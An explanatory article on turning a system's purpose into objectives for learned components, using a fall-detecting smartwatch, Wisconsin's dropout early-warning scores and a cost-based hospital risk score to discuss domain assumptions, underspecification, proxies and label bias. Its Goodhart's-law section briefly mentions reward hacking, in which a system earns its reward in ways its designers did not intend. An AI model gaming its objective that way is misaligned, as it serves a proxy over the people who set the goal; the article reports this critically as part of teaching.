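# Specifying goals and objectives for machine-learning components in engineered systems

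## How the purpose of a system becomes the objective of a learned component

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include speech recognisers, spam filters and the detectors that find pedestrians in a car's camera images. Each is part of a larger system that includes hardware, ordinary code and people. The purpose of that system is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve in the world. Training needs a narrower target that a computer can calculate, such as a label on each example, a score to maximise or a set of tests to pass. This written or coded target is the component's specified objective. Specifying goals for machine learning is the engineering work of turning the purpose into a specified objective, then checking whether a component that does well on the objective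 also serves the purpose.

The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* describes a smartwatch that detects falls by elderly people, who may be unable to get up afterward. The watch contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measure its movement and rotation. A learned model takes their readings and outputs "fall detected" or nothing. After a detected fall, a hand-written controller waits 30 seconds and, unless the wearer presses an "I'm fine" button, calls emergency responders through the connected phone. The system's purpose is to get help to people who fall, but the model is trained only on sensor readings and labels.

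### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

In the 1990s, before modern machine learning, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the vocabulary for describing that distance. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including what it means to control an event and to refine a requirement.

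In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) starts from the view that requirements concern the world and leave the computer out. He calls the programmed computer the "machine" and the part of the world it interacts with the "environment". A requirement states what we want to happen in the environment, such as the lift coming to a floor when a passenger presses the button there. A domain assumption is a belief about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does, and the design relies on it. One example is that if the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. A specification describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, and it mentions only events that both share, such as a sensor switching on.

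Jackson's lift shows how the three fit together. The machine cannot detect the car's position directly, but it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor, which is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it. A rising car coasts for another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can therefore simply require the machine to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car then halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, near enough for the passenger to step out. The specification guarantees this result only if the assumption about coasting holds.

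With D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation is

D, S ⊨ R

This means that in any world where D holds and the machine behaves as S describes, R also holds. (Jackson writes E for the environment and uses the sign ⊢, "can be proved from".) He insists that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. The teaching slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrate the point with traffic lights. Lights that never show green in both directions prevent collisions only if drivers obey them and the cars work. If nobody can show that R follows, the slides give three possible explanations: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the machine does too little, or the assumptions are too weak.

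Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show how to turn a requirement into a specification, using a zoo turnstile as an example. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The machine receives no signal when a visitor enters and cannot make anyone insert a coin; it controls only the lock. But a visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier, so the requirement about entries can become a specification of when to lock and unlock the barrier. Under their rules, a finished specification mentions only events that the machine shares with the environment, constrains only events that the machine controls, and depends only on what has already happened.

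The same applies to the watch. The requirement "Call responders when the wearer has fallen" refers to falling, which no sensor measures. The specification has to use sensor readings, button presses and outgoing calls, and domain assumptions have to connect these to actual falls. The requirement, the specification or the assumptions can be wrong even when the other two are right, as these cases from *Gathering Requirements* show.

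| Part | For the watch | A fault in this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Responders go to the wearer's home after a fall | The wearer falls somewhere else, and help goes to an empty house |
| Domain assumption | The GPS position is the place of the fall | GPS turns out to be unreliable inside buildings |
| Specification | Output a call 30 seconds after "fall detected" | The text omits the cancel button, so a wearer who is fine still gets an emergency call |
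| Implementation | The code does what the specification describes | The controller waits 120 seconds instead of 30 |

The parts may also fail to ensure together that the requirement is met, even if each is accurate about its own subject. For example, this happens if phone connections sometimes drop and the specification contains no retry.

Engineers have many tools for finding the last kind of fault in the table, and they give it most of their attention. *Gathering Requirements* treats wrong assumptions as the more pressing problem in almost every discussion of safety, security or fairness, and supports this with an accident that involved no machine learning. Airbus software had to block an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, while it was in the air. The designers assumed the aircraft was on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned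 faster than 72 knots. When Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in 1993, in rain and strong wind, the wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight, so for several seconds neither condition held. The requirement was sound and the code followed its specification, but the software blocked the reversers on the ground and the aircraft overran the runway.

Software alone cannot meet some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot identify individual passengers, so someone would have to change it first. A fall detector in a watch has the same limit. If a prankster shakes the watch on its sleeping owner's nightstand, the detector cannot distinguish this from a fall without another sensor that shows whether the watch is on the owner's wrist.

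### Goals at four levels

People set requirements to serve further goals. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, another chapter of the same textbook, sorts these into goals for the organisation, the product, the users and the model. The watchmaker wants revenue. The product should bring help to people who have fallen. Wearers want that help without stigma or needless ambulances, and emergency responders want notifications they can use. The goal for the model is nearly always some form of accuracy. Because progress towards an organisation's goals, such as long-term profit, is slow to appear, companies usually track leading indicators instead, such as the number of new and cancelled subscriptions.

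Improving a model often advances the higher-level goals it is meant to serve, but not always. The chapter's counterexample, based on a real project, is a chatbot for law firms' websites. A marketing company licenses the chatbot to attorneys, who pay for it because they hope to win clients, but visitors to the websites want free legal answers. If the company improves the language model, more visitors get a full answer and leave, and fewer contact an attorney. A mediocre model that answers simple questions and refers harder ones to a lawyer may serve both the attorneys and the company better. It may not serve the visitors better, and measuring the model's accuracy cannot settle whose goal should take priority.

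The watch has a similar but less obvious conflict. Lowering the model's threshold for reporting a fall catches more falls, but it also interrupts more people who are only gardening or clapping, some of whom will stop wearing the watch. Someone with authority over the product has to decide how to balance missed falls against false alarms, or the training data and the metric will determine the balance by default.

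### Whether to use machine learning

The first decision is whether to use a learned component at all. *When to use Machine Learning* argues that engineers who can write the algorithm by hand very often should, because learned models make mistakes and are expensive to build and maintain. It uses a list by the engineer Geoff Hulten of problems that can justify the expense. Some are intrinsically hard because nobody knows how to program a solution; speech recognition is the standard example. Some are so big that hand-written rules would become unmaintainable, and others change so often that the rules would always be out of date. Fall detection is mainly a hard problem, because swatting a fly can produce readings that look like a fall, and it is difficult to write rules that distinguish the two.

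Even for a suitable problem, the surrounding system must tolerate or catch the model's mistakes, because every learned model will sometimes be wrong. For example, a doctor can confirm a model's cancer prediction with a biopsy before anyone operates. The watch's 30-second delay and button catch false alarms but don't help with a missed fall, since an unconscious wearer cannot correct the model. The chapter advises against machine learning where correctness is essential and a precise specification exists, as in an accounting system. There must also be enough good data, and new data must keep coming if the problem changes. Finally, the benefits must exceed the costs, including the cost of people who oversee the model and deal with its errors.

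Google's *Understand the problem*, a guide for developers, recommends comparing a model's benefits with those of a simple rule that the team has already built and tuned. It also asks engineers to state the goal without mentioning machine learning, and to check that the product can act on the model's predictions, because a prediction that changes nothing has no value. In one exercise, a call centre wants to tell callers how long they will wait. The team has a rough formula in mind, callers on hold divided by staff and multiplied by ten minutes, but worries that it is too crude. The guide advises building and improving the formula first. For the watch, an equivalent rule might raise an alarm when acceleration passes a fixed limit and little movement follows. If a trained model performs only slightly better than that rule, the team should probably keep the rule.

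Google's current guidance also has engineers choose between a predictive model, a generative model and no machine learning, a choice that older checklists lacked. A predictive model outputs something like "spam" or a travel time, which a team can usually check against what happened. A generative model produces text, images or other content to suit a user's intent. A team can often use one without first training it for the task, but *When to use Machine Learning* warns that developers still need data to design and test their prompts. The fall detector is predictive. Writing a short summary of the incident for the ambulance crew would call for a generative model, and the team would have to decide what counts as a correct summary before it could test for one.

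### Data in place of a specification

If the team goes ahead, the controller's specification is a sentence that anyone can check the code against. The best specification that *Gathering Requirements* can offer for the model is that it should report a fall when the sensor inputs resemble earlier training data. According to Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026) in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, the model behaves as "a learned specification derived from data", which is why a system can misbehave even when its code is technically correct.

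Engineers have tried to turn this into a discipline. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposed treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification, and concluded that machine-learning models lacked both. With language models, this idea is now used in practice. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a style of development in which teams write requirements directly as curated test sets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, and rerun the tests for as long as the system is in service.

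A drawback of this arrangement is that any peculiarity in how the training examples were produced becomes part of the specification without anyone writing it down. Each example for the watch consists of sensor readings and a target label, which is what the model learns to predict (here, fall or no fall). If the examples all come from one network of senior homes, the model learns what falls look like on the floors of those homes, and a plush carpet in a private house may produce a different pattern of acceleration. If wearers take the watch off for gardening because it keeps raising false alarms, later data will contain even less gardening and the false alarms will continue. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem in Jackson and Zave's terms. For a learned component, the specification S is often incomplete and the domain assumptions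 D are often implicit, so a system can meet its requirement under the conditions its builders had in mind and violate it under other conditions that are equally part of its intended use.

More representative data would help with the carpets, but it would not remove the separate problem of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues brought to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the same source as the training data. The test score then gives no reason to prefer one of these models to another, and which one training produces depends on chance factors such as the random numbers it starts with.

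Their main demonstration used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary test photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, as expected, but the standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its earlier value. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

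A medical experiment produced a similar result on a smaller scale. Ten models that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the random start of their final training stage, varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A statistical test suggested that chance variation from the smaller sample did not easily account for the difference, although only 287 test images came from that camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set.

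An underspecified training process may produce a good model on one run and a poor one on the next, with equal test scores. This differs from the better-known case in which the training data lead every model to the same fault. For example, the same paper describes a skin-cancer classifier that came to rely on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and retraining it would have reproduced the fault. D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing explicitly for each important behaviour that the ordinary test set does not guarantee. If the watch has to recognise a slow slide from a chair as a fall, the tests must include slow slides.

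### Measuring a fall detector

Before release, a team normally relies on offline evaluation, running the model on stored data. It also needs a success criterion, which is a measure and the threshold that counts as good enough. The two most important measures for a detector are sensitivity (also known as recall), the share of real falls that it reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real falls.

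Some illustrative figures show how far apart the two can lie. Say that 10,000 people wear the watch and that between them they fall 20 times a day. A detector with 95% sensitivity reports 19 of those falls. If it also raises 100 false alarms a day, there are 119 alarms in all, and

precision = 19 / 119 ≈ 16%

About five in six alarms are false. This is more because falls are rare than because the model performs poorly, since a wearer gets a false alarm only about once every hundred days.

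Accuracy alone would hide all of this. If each wearer's day counts as one case, with at most one event, the detector is right on 9,899 of 10,000 cases, just under 99%. A watch that never reports anything would score higher, with 9,980 correct.

The model's precision also differs from the precision of the calls that reach an ambulance service. Suppose wearers cancel 90 of the 100 false alarms within the 30 seconds, and nobody who has really fallen cancels. Responders then receive 29 calls a day, of which 19 (about 66%) are genuine. The precision the team should demand of the model therefore depends on a domain assumption about when wearers cancel alarms. If half the wearers never notice the prompt, the same model, with the same test score, will cause far more needless ambulance trips.

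Counting presses of "I'm fine" in the log is an easy way for the company to measure false alarms, but it raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept that its users have in mind. *Gathering Requirements* points out that some people who fall are embarrassed and press the button anyway. The log then records a real fall as a false alarm, and if the company later trains on its logs, the next model learns from the wrong label. Collecting more presses will not help, because an error in one direction does not average out as random noise does. Separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now" might help. The button press is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. *Setting and Measuring Goals* connects the appeal of convenient proxies with the joke about the drunkard who looks for his keys under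 the streetlight, where he can see, instead of a block away, where he dropped them.

An adequate proxy can also become less reliable once someone has a reason to influence it. This is Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The lecture slides *Goals and Measurement* give university rankings as an example. Schools improved what the formula counted, such as their facilities, while tuition fees, which it left out, rose. One young university paid leading mathematicians as visitors and asked them to add its name to their publications, and its mathematics department entered a worldwide top ten. Machine optimisation has the same effect without any intent to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a system obtains its reward in an effective way that its designers did not intend, often while optimising the stated objective exactly. At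 the watch company, a manager with a bonus for reducing "I'm fine" presses could earn it by making the button harder to find.

### The requirement gap and the environment gap

The relation D, S ⊨ R can hold while the system fails, because R may misstate what people want and D may misdescribe the world. The requirement gap is the difference between what the responsible people want and the requirements as stated, as when help arrives at an empty house. The environment gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those met in use, such as the plush carpets. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the environment gap the "model gap" and argues that even a formal proof closes neither gap.

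The requirement gap and the environment gap call for different work. People often discover what they want only when they see something running, so a team can narrow the requirement gap before any model exists by having a person play the model's part. An operator watches a test user on live video and manually sends messages to the watch. Prospective customers who asked for fully automatic emergency calls may change their minds after a wave of the hand triggers one. To narrow the environment gap, the team needs readings from carpeted homes and continued checks after release, since floors, habits and customers change. Recording another thousand falls in the original senior homes might well raise the test score, but it would not narrow either gap.

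## A school dropout predictor: accurate forecasts and the question of whether to predict at all

For about a decade, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) forecast which pupils would finish high school on time. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but nobody has been able to show that they kept more pupils in school.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate within four years, one of the highest rates in the United States, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for White students and 75% for Black students. The department's description of the system, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, puts the number of dropouts at about 6,000 a year. Most leave in the 11th or 12th grade, but the signs typically appear in the middle grades, so the department wanted schools to learn of them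 early enough to help. It also wanted to narrow the gaps between groups. *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015) explains that the system used only records the state already required, so schools had no new data to collect.

The target label was whether a pupil graduated within four years of entering high school. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, using more than 40 features such as attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores, race, family income and the make-up of the pupil's year group. Because the department had to wait for outcomes, the training data was old. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

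Schools saw a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating on time, and a risk label. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the rule for the labels:

- high risk if score + margin of error < 78.5
- low risk if score − margin of error > 78.5
- moderate risk otherwise

The margin was nearly always about 3 points, so "high risk" meant a score below roughly 75.5. About 11% of students received that label and 6% the moderate one. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first, and called the score a "starting point for inquiry". Counsellors mainly used the labels to sort new ninth-graders. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score, and nobody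 systematically recorded what they did. Whether a score helped a student graduate therefore depended on the domain assumption that schools had effective help and would give it to students labelled high risk.

### Accurate scores, uncertain effect

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 students, whose scores and outcomes were known. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, meaning a randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

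The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, though they ranked students more accurately. They did so more for White students. White students with scores of around 35 and non-White students with scores of around 60 both graduated at a rate of 80%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached these White students before non-White students at equal risk, working against the aim of narrowing the gaps.

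A high-risk label should prompt help that keeps the student from dropping out, which would make the forecast wrong. If the help worked perfectly, students labeled high-risk would graduate as often as anyone else, and the system would look inaccurate. The accuracy of the scores after release therefore cannot show whether the system worked.

To estimate the effect on graduation, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. A student whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets the high-risk label, and a student at 78.6 gets the moderate one. The two are otherwise nearly alike, so which label each gets is almost random. The researchers fitted one line to the graduation rates within one point below the cutoff and another to those within one point above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

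For the 1,888 students near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Doubling the width of the window around the boundary reduced the 4.8-point estimate to 2.4, and halving the width raised it to 5.7. A true gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are compatible with either a gain of that size or no gain.

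The method measures only the label's effect at the cutoff. Staff could also see the score, and the department let schools set their own thresholds, so a school that used DEWS well might have treated the two students in the example alike. The researchers therefore also tested whether the system's outputs helped to predict graduation after accounting for all the students' other features, as the outputs should if they had changed what happened to students. That test could not rule out zero effect either. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere are not much more encouraging. In one trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

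In September 2023 The Markup (2023) reported civil-rights concerns about the system's use of race, which US law allows only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Preventing dropout might be such an interest, but the argument is weak if the system does not prevent it. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 and told districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. In August 2026 its website still described the system's future as under evaluation.

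### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 students. One used every feature, and the other used only facts about the student's surroundings, such as average test scores at the school, spending per pupil and household income in the district. In a test set of about 40,000 students, they compared the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk. Of the students chosen using every feature, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen using surroundings alone.

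They argue that this difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. If help adds 5 points to the chance of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, it produces as many extra graduates in a group at 68% as in a group at 61%. Choosing by school is also cheaper and easier to explain, and it allows remedies that can't be given to students individually, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

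This argument depends heavily on the assumption of an equal effect, which the Wisconsin data cannot confirm or refute. In a test set of that size, 11% is about 4,400 students. Roughly 1,700 of those chosen by individual score did not graduate on time, compared with 1,400 of those chosen by surroundings. If help works for a fixed share of the students who would otherwise fail, choosing by individual score would help about a fifth more students graduate on time. But there is some reason to expect choosing by surroundings to work better, since that group had better attendance and test scores and may have been easier to bring up to the standard for graduation.

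Choosing by school also misses struggling students in good schools. The individual model gave about 10% of the students in the test set less than a 90% chance of graduating even though their surroundings did not place them in the high-risk group. The researchers reply that such schools have fewer at-risk students and more staff time for each. They also warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by income and race.

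### When a forecast is enough

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer described the underlying distinction in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). Let Π be the payoff, D the decision and Y the outcome that matters. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

dΠ/dD = ∂Π/∂D + (∂Π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D)

The first part is the decision's value for a given outcome, and calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second is the value that comes from the decision's effect on the outcome, and calculating that requires knowledge of cause and effect. A forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because umbrellas do not affect the rain. But someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which they can't learn from a forecast.

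Tutoring a student at risk of dropping out is meant to change the predicted outcome. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) notes that a forecast improves nothing without such an action. A forecast can still help a school choose whom to tutor, provided that the students at greatest risk are also those who gain most from tutoring. That may not be the case, since a student with a 20% chance of graduating may have troubles that no school counsellor can fix, while one with a 75% chance may need only a few conversations.

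### The argument over predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) takes such doubts much further. The term predictive optimisation here covers systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The paper's examples include COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Vendors promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but the paper argues that recurring flaws defeat those promises and that better technology will not easily fix these flaws.

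The draft lists seven flaws in predictive optimisation. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The label may differ from what the institution cares about. The people a system meets in use may differ from those in its training data, and life outcomes may be hard to predict. Accuracy can vary between groups in ways that adjusting the algorithm does not fix. People often have no real means of contesting a decision, and they may change their behaviour to suit the measure. The draft concluded that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. The 2024 journal version, for which Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other items, argues that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". The post *AI cannot predict the future* offers a rubric of 27 questions to help people apply the argument.

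The Wisconsin case supports part of this critique. There was a gap between prediction and decision, and accuracy differed between White and non-White students. But graduation was fairly predictable, so the objection that social outcomes are hard to predict has less force there.

The main reply is that people in institutions without a model still make forecasts, and theirs may be worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. In their simulations, following an algorithm's ranking of risk instead of the judges' decisions reduced every category of crime, and could do so while lowering the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. One reason was that the judges treated noise as signal.

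Bail suits prediction well because the effect of the decision is largely known in advance. A defendant in jail cannot skip court. The result doesn't show that an algorithm would help a school whose staff are unsure what works, but it does raise the question of how DEWS compared with counsellors' own judgement, which the Wisconsin study left open. When the state withdrew the scores, it told schools to keep using local data, and the people reading those data may make the same mistakes as the judges.

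Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they found large benefits at no net cost to the government. They called for much more development and careful evaluation, but did not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programmes. Both sides of the debate want evidence about effects, and they disagree mainly about whether to presume against a system until that evidence is available.

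### Better prediction or more places

Even a useful forecast competes for money with the help itself. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask when an agency should improve its model and when it should pay for more places. Let β be the share of the population that the agency wants to find, such as the poorest 20%, and α the share it can afford to screen. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The value V of the system is the fraction of the worst-off who are among the people screened. If outcomes and errors follow normal distributions,

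V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cutoff on the standard normal curve. Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation √R², the predicted and the actual outcome, both fall below their cutoffs. The prediction-access ratio (PAR) then compares two small improvements of equal size Δ:

PAR = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

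An agency should add places if their cost, divided by the cost of the better predictions, is less than the PAR.

The paper proves that for small steps the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and the agency can screen no more people than it wants to find. Most real programmes are roughly in this range. Better prediction helps more than adding places when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. When places are very scarce, the ratio grows roughly as α^(−1/(1−R²)), so adding places helps far more than improving prediction.

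For example, if α = β = 20% and R² = 0.25, the formula gives V ≈ 44%. Screening one more percent of the population finds about 1.6 percentage points more of the worst-off, while raising R² by 0.01 finds about 0.6 points more. The extra screening is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than about 2.7 times as much as the increase in R².

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked the theory on records of 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany. Their model had an R² of only 0.15, but using it to screen 10% of jobseekers found 28% of those who would be out of work for over a year, and screening 25% found 56%. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper lost only 1–8% of the larger model's value, which an office could recover by screening a few more people. However, the measure V does not penalize needless screening, and it counts people found whether or not anyone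 then helps them.

### What a model adds to a simple rule

Google's advice to compare a model with a well-tuned simple rule comes down to a short calculation, which counts only the decisions on which the two differ:

net gain = (decisions changed × extra benefit of each) − extra cost

Suppose a state can offer mentoring to 6,000 students a year. It could choose them by school, using a simple rule, or by individual score, using a model. The model would replace 2,000 of the students the rule picks. Without help, 1,920 students (32%) on the rule's list would fail to graduate, compared with 2,340 (39%) on the model's list. The model costs $600,000 a year more than the rule, which would pay for 600 more mentoring places at $1,000 each. Of the students next in line under the rule, 28% would fail to graduate without help.

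| What mentoring does | Extra graduates from the model | Extra graduates from 600 more places |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to every student's chance | 0 | 30 |
| Rescues one in seven who would otherwise fail | 60 | 24 |
| Rescues one in seven, but schools follow only a third of the model's changes | 20 | 24 |

In the second row, the model adds 420 students who would otherwise fail, and mentoring rescues a seventh of them. Each changed place is worth 0.03 of a graduate, so

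net gain = 2,000 × 0.03 × (value of one graduate) − $600,000

The model is worth its cost if the state values an extra graduate at more than $10,000, and it does better than the extra places. In the first row, it wastes money even though its forecasts are equally accurate.

The state could find out which row it is in by mentoring a random half of the 2,000 students whom only the model picks and a random half of the 2,000 whom only the rule picks, then comparing the effect of mentoring in the two groups. With one year's students, each estimate would be uncertain by about 4 points either way, nearly as much as the effect itself, so the state would need several cohorts and would have to wait years for each to reach graduation.

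## A health-risk score trained on cost: choosing what to predict

The Wisconsin model predicted graduation, the outcome the state cared about. Many American hospitals have used risk scores to find the patients who most need extra care, but the scores predict how much each patient will cost.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these scores at a large academic hospital. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the product was Impact Pro, sold by the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum. The hospital used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted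 doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Places in the programme are expensive, so they should go to the patients who would gain most. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, so the task becomes predicting need. But no medical database records need directly. Cost is the obvious substitute, because every insurance claim records it, sicker people generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them on how accurately they predicted cost.

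The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. Its developers excluded race from the inputs.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs and target label for this algorithm, and they could link each score to the hospital's health records. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015.

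The score looked fair when measured against cost but not when measured against illness. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes than White patients with equal scores, by a margin that Obermeyer and colleagues associate with a 30% difference in mortality.

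To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the swaps relied on how ill patients actually were that year, information that no model could have in advance, 46.5% is a better guide to the size of the disparity than to what a new model would achieve.

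Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random from the same bands of scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been chosen from each band.

### A perfect forecast of the wrong quantity

A simple model shows how a score can be right about cost and wrong about illness. Let N be a patient's need, expressed as the cost of treating everything that is wrong, and let A be access, the share of that care the patient actually gets. Then cost is

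C = A × N

A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the score R = A × N, so it ranks patients by need and access together. Two patients with the same score have needs of R / A, and the one with less access is therefore sicker. A real model predicts only an average, but the result carries over. If E[N | R, group] is the average need of a group's members who have score R, the hospital's data showed

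E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[N | R, Black] > E[N | R, White]

This is label bias, an error that comes from the difference between the target label and the quantity of interest.

Suppose two patients each need $40,000 of care. The first lives near a hospital and has paid sick leave, while the second has neither. A third patient is less ill than either but has the same access to care as the first. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $30,000.

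| Patient | Need | Access | Cost, and perfect score | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40,000 | 90% | $36,000 | Yes |
| Second | $40,000 | 60% | $24,000 | No |
| Third | $34,000 | 90% | $30,600 | Yes |

The second patient would have to need more than $50,000 of care to get in, whereas the first and third qualify at about $33,300.

The hospital's figures fit this picture fairly well. Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year, more than White patients, because they had more illnesses. But they cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If cost rose in proportion to illness, which is only roughly true, their access to care would be 8,442 / 10,243, or about 82%, of White patients' access. They would then be about 21% sicker at equal cost, close to the 26.3% gap at the top of the scale. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of the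 lower spending, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, and less trust in doctors. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis.

### Why accuracy, data and removing race would not help

The model in the example makes no errors, so better accuracy cannot improve it. Training a real model on claims from another million patients would only help it estimate A × N more precisely. Removing race did not solve the problem either. The developers had already removed it, but the remaining inputs, such as past spending, still carried information about access. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such scores, argues that race can even be a useful input if the label is right, because it may help the model predict need.

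Additional inputs can make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a condition under which they do. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy used as the label, X the existing inputs and Z a possible extra one. The fuller model predicts Ŷ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. If

Cov(Ŷ, Y | X) ≤ 0

then leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good, measured by average squared error. The condition says that among people with the same X, the fuller model's predictions do not rise with the true outcome, and may fall as it rises.

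For example, suppose two patients have the same recorded diagnoses, but one lives beside a hospital. Doctors record that patient's illnesses more readily, so he or she probably has less undiagnosed illness than the other patient. Living near the hospital also predicts higher spending next year. Adding distance to the hospital as an input would therefore improve the cost forecast but worsen the ranking by need. The usual advice to include every available input does hold when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

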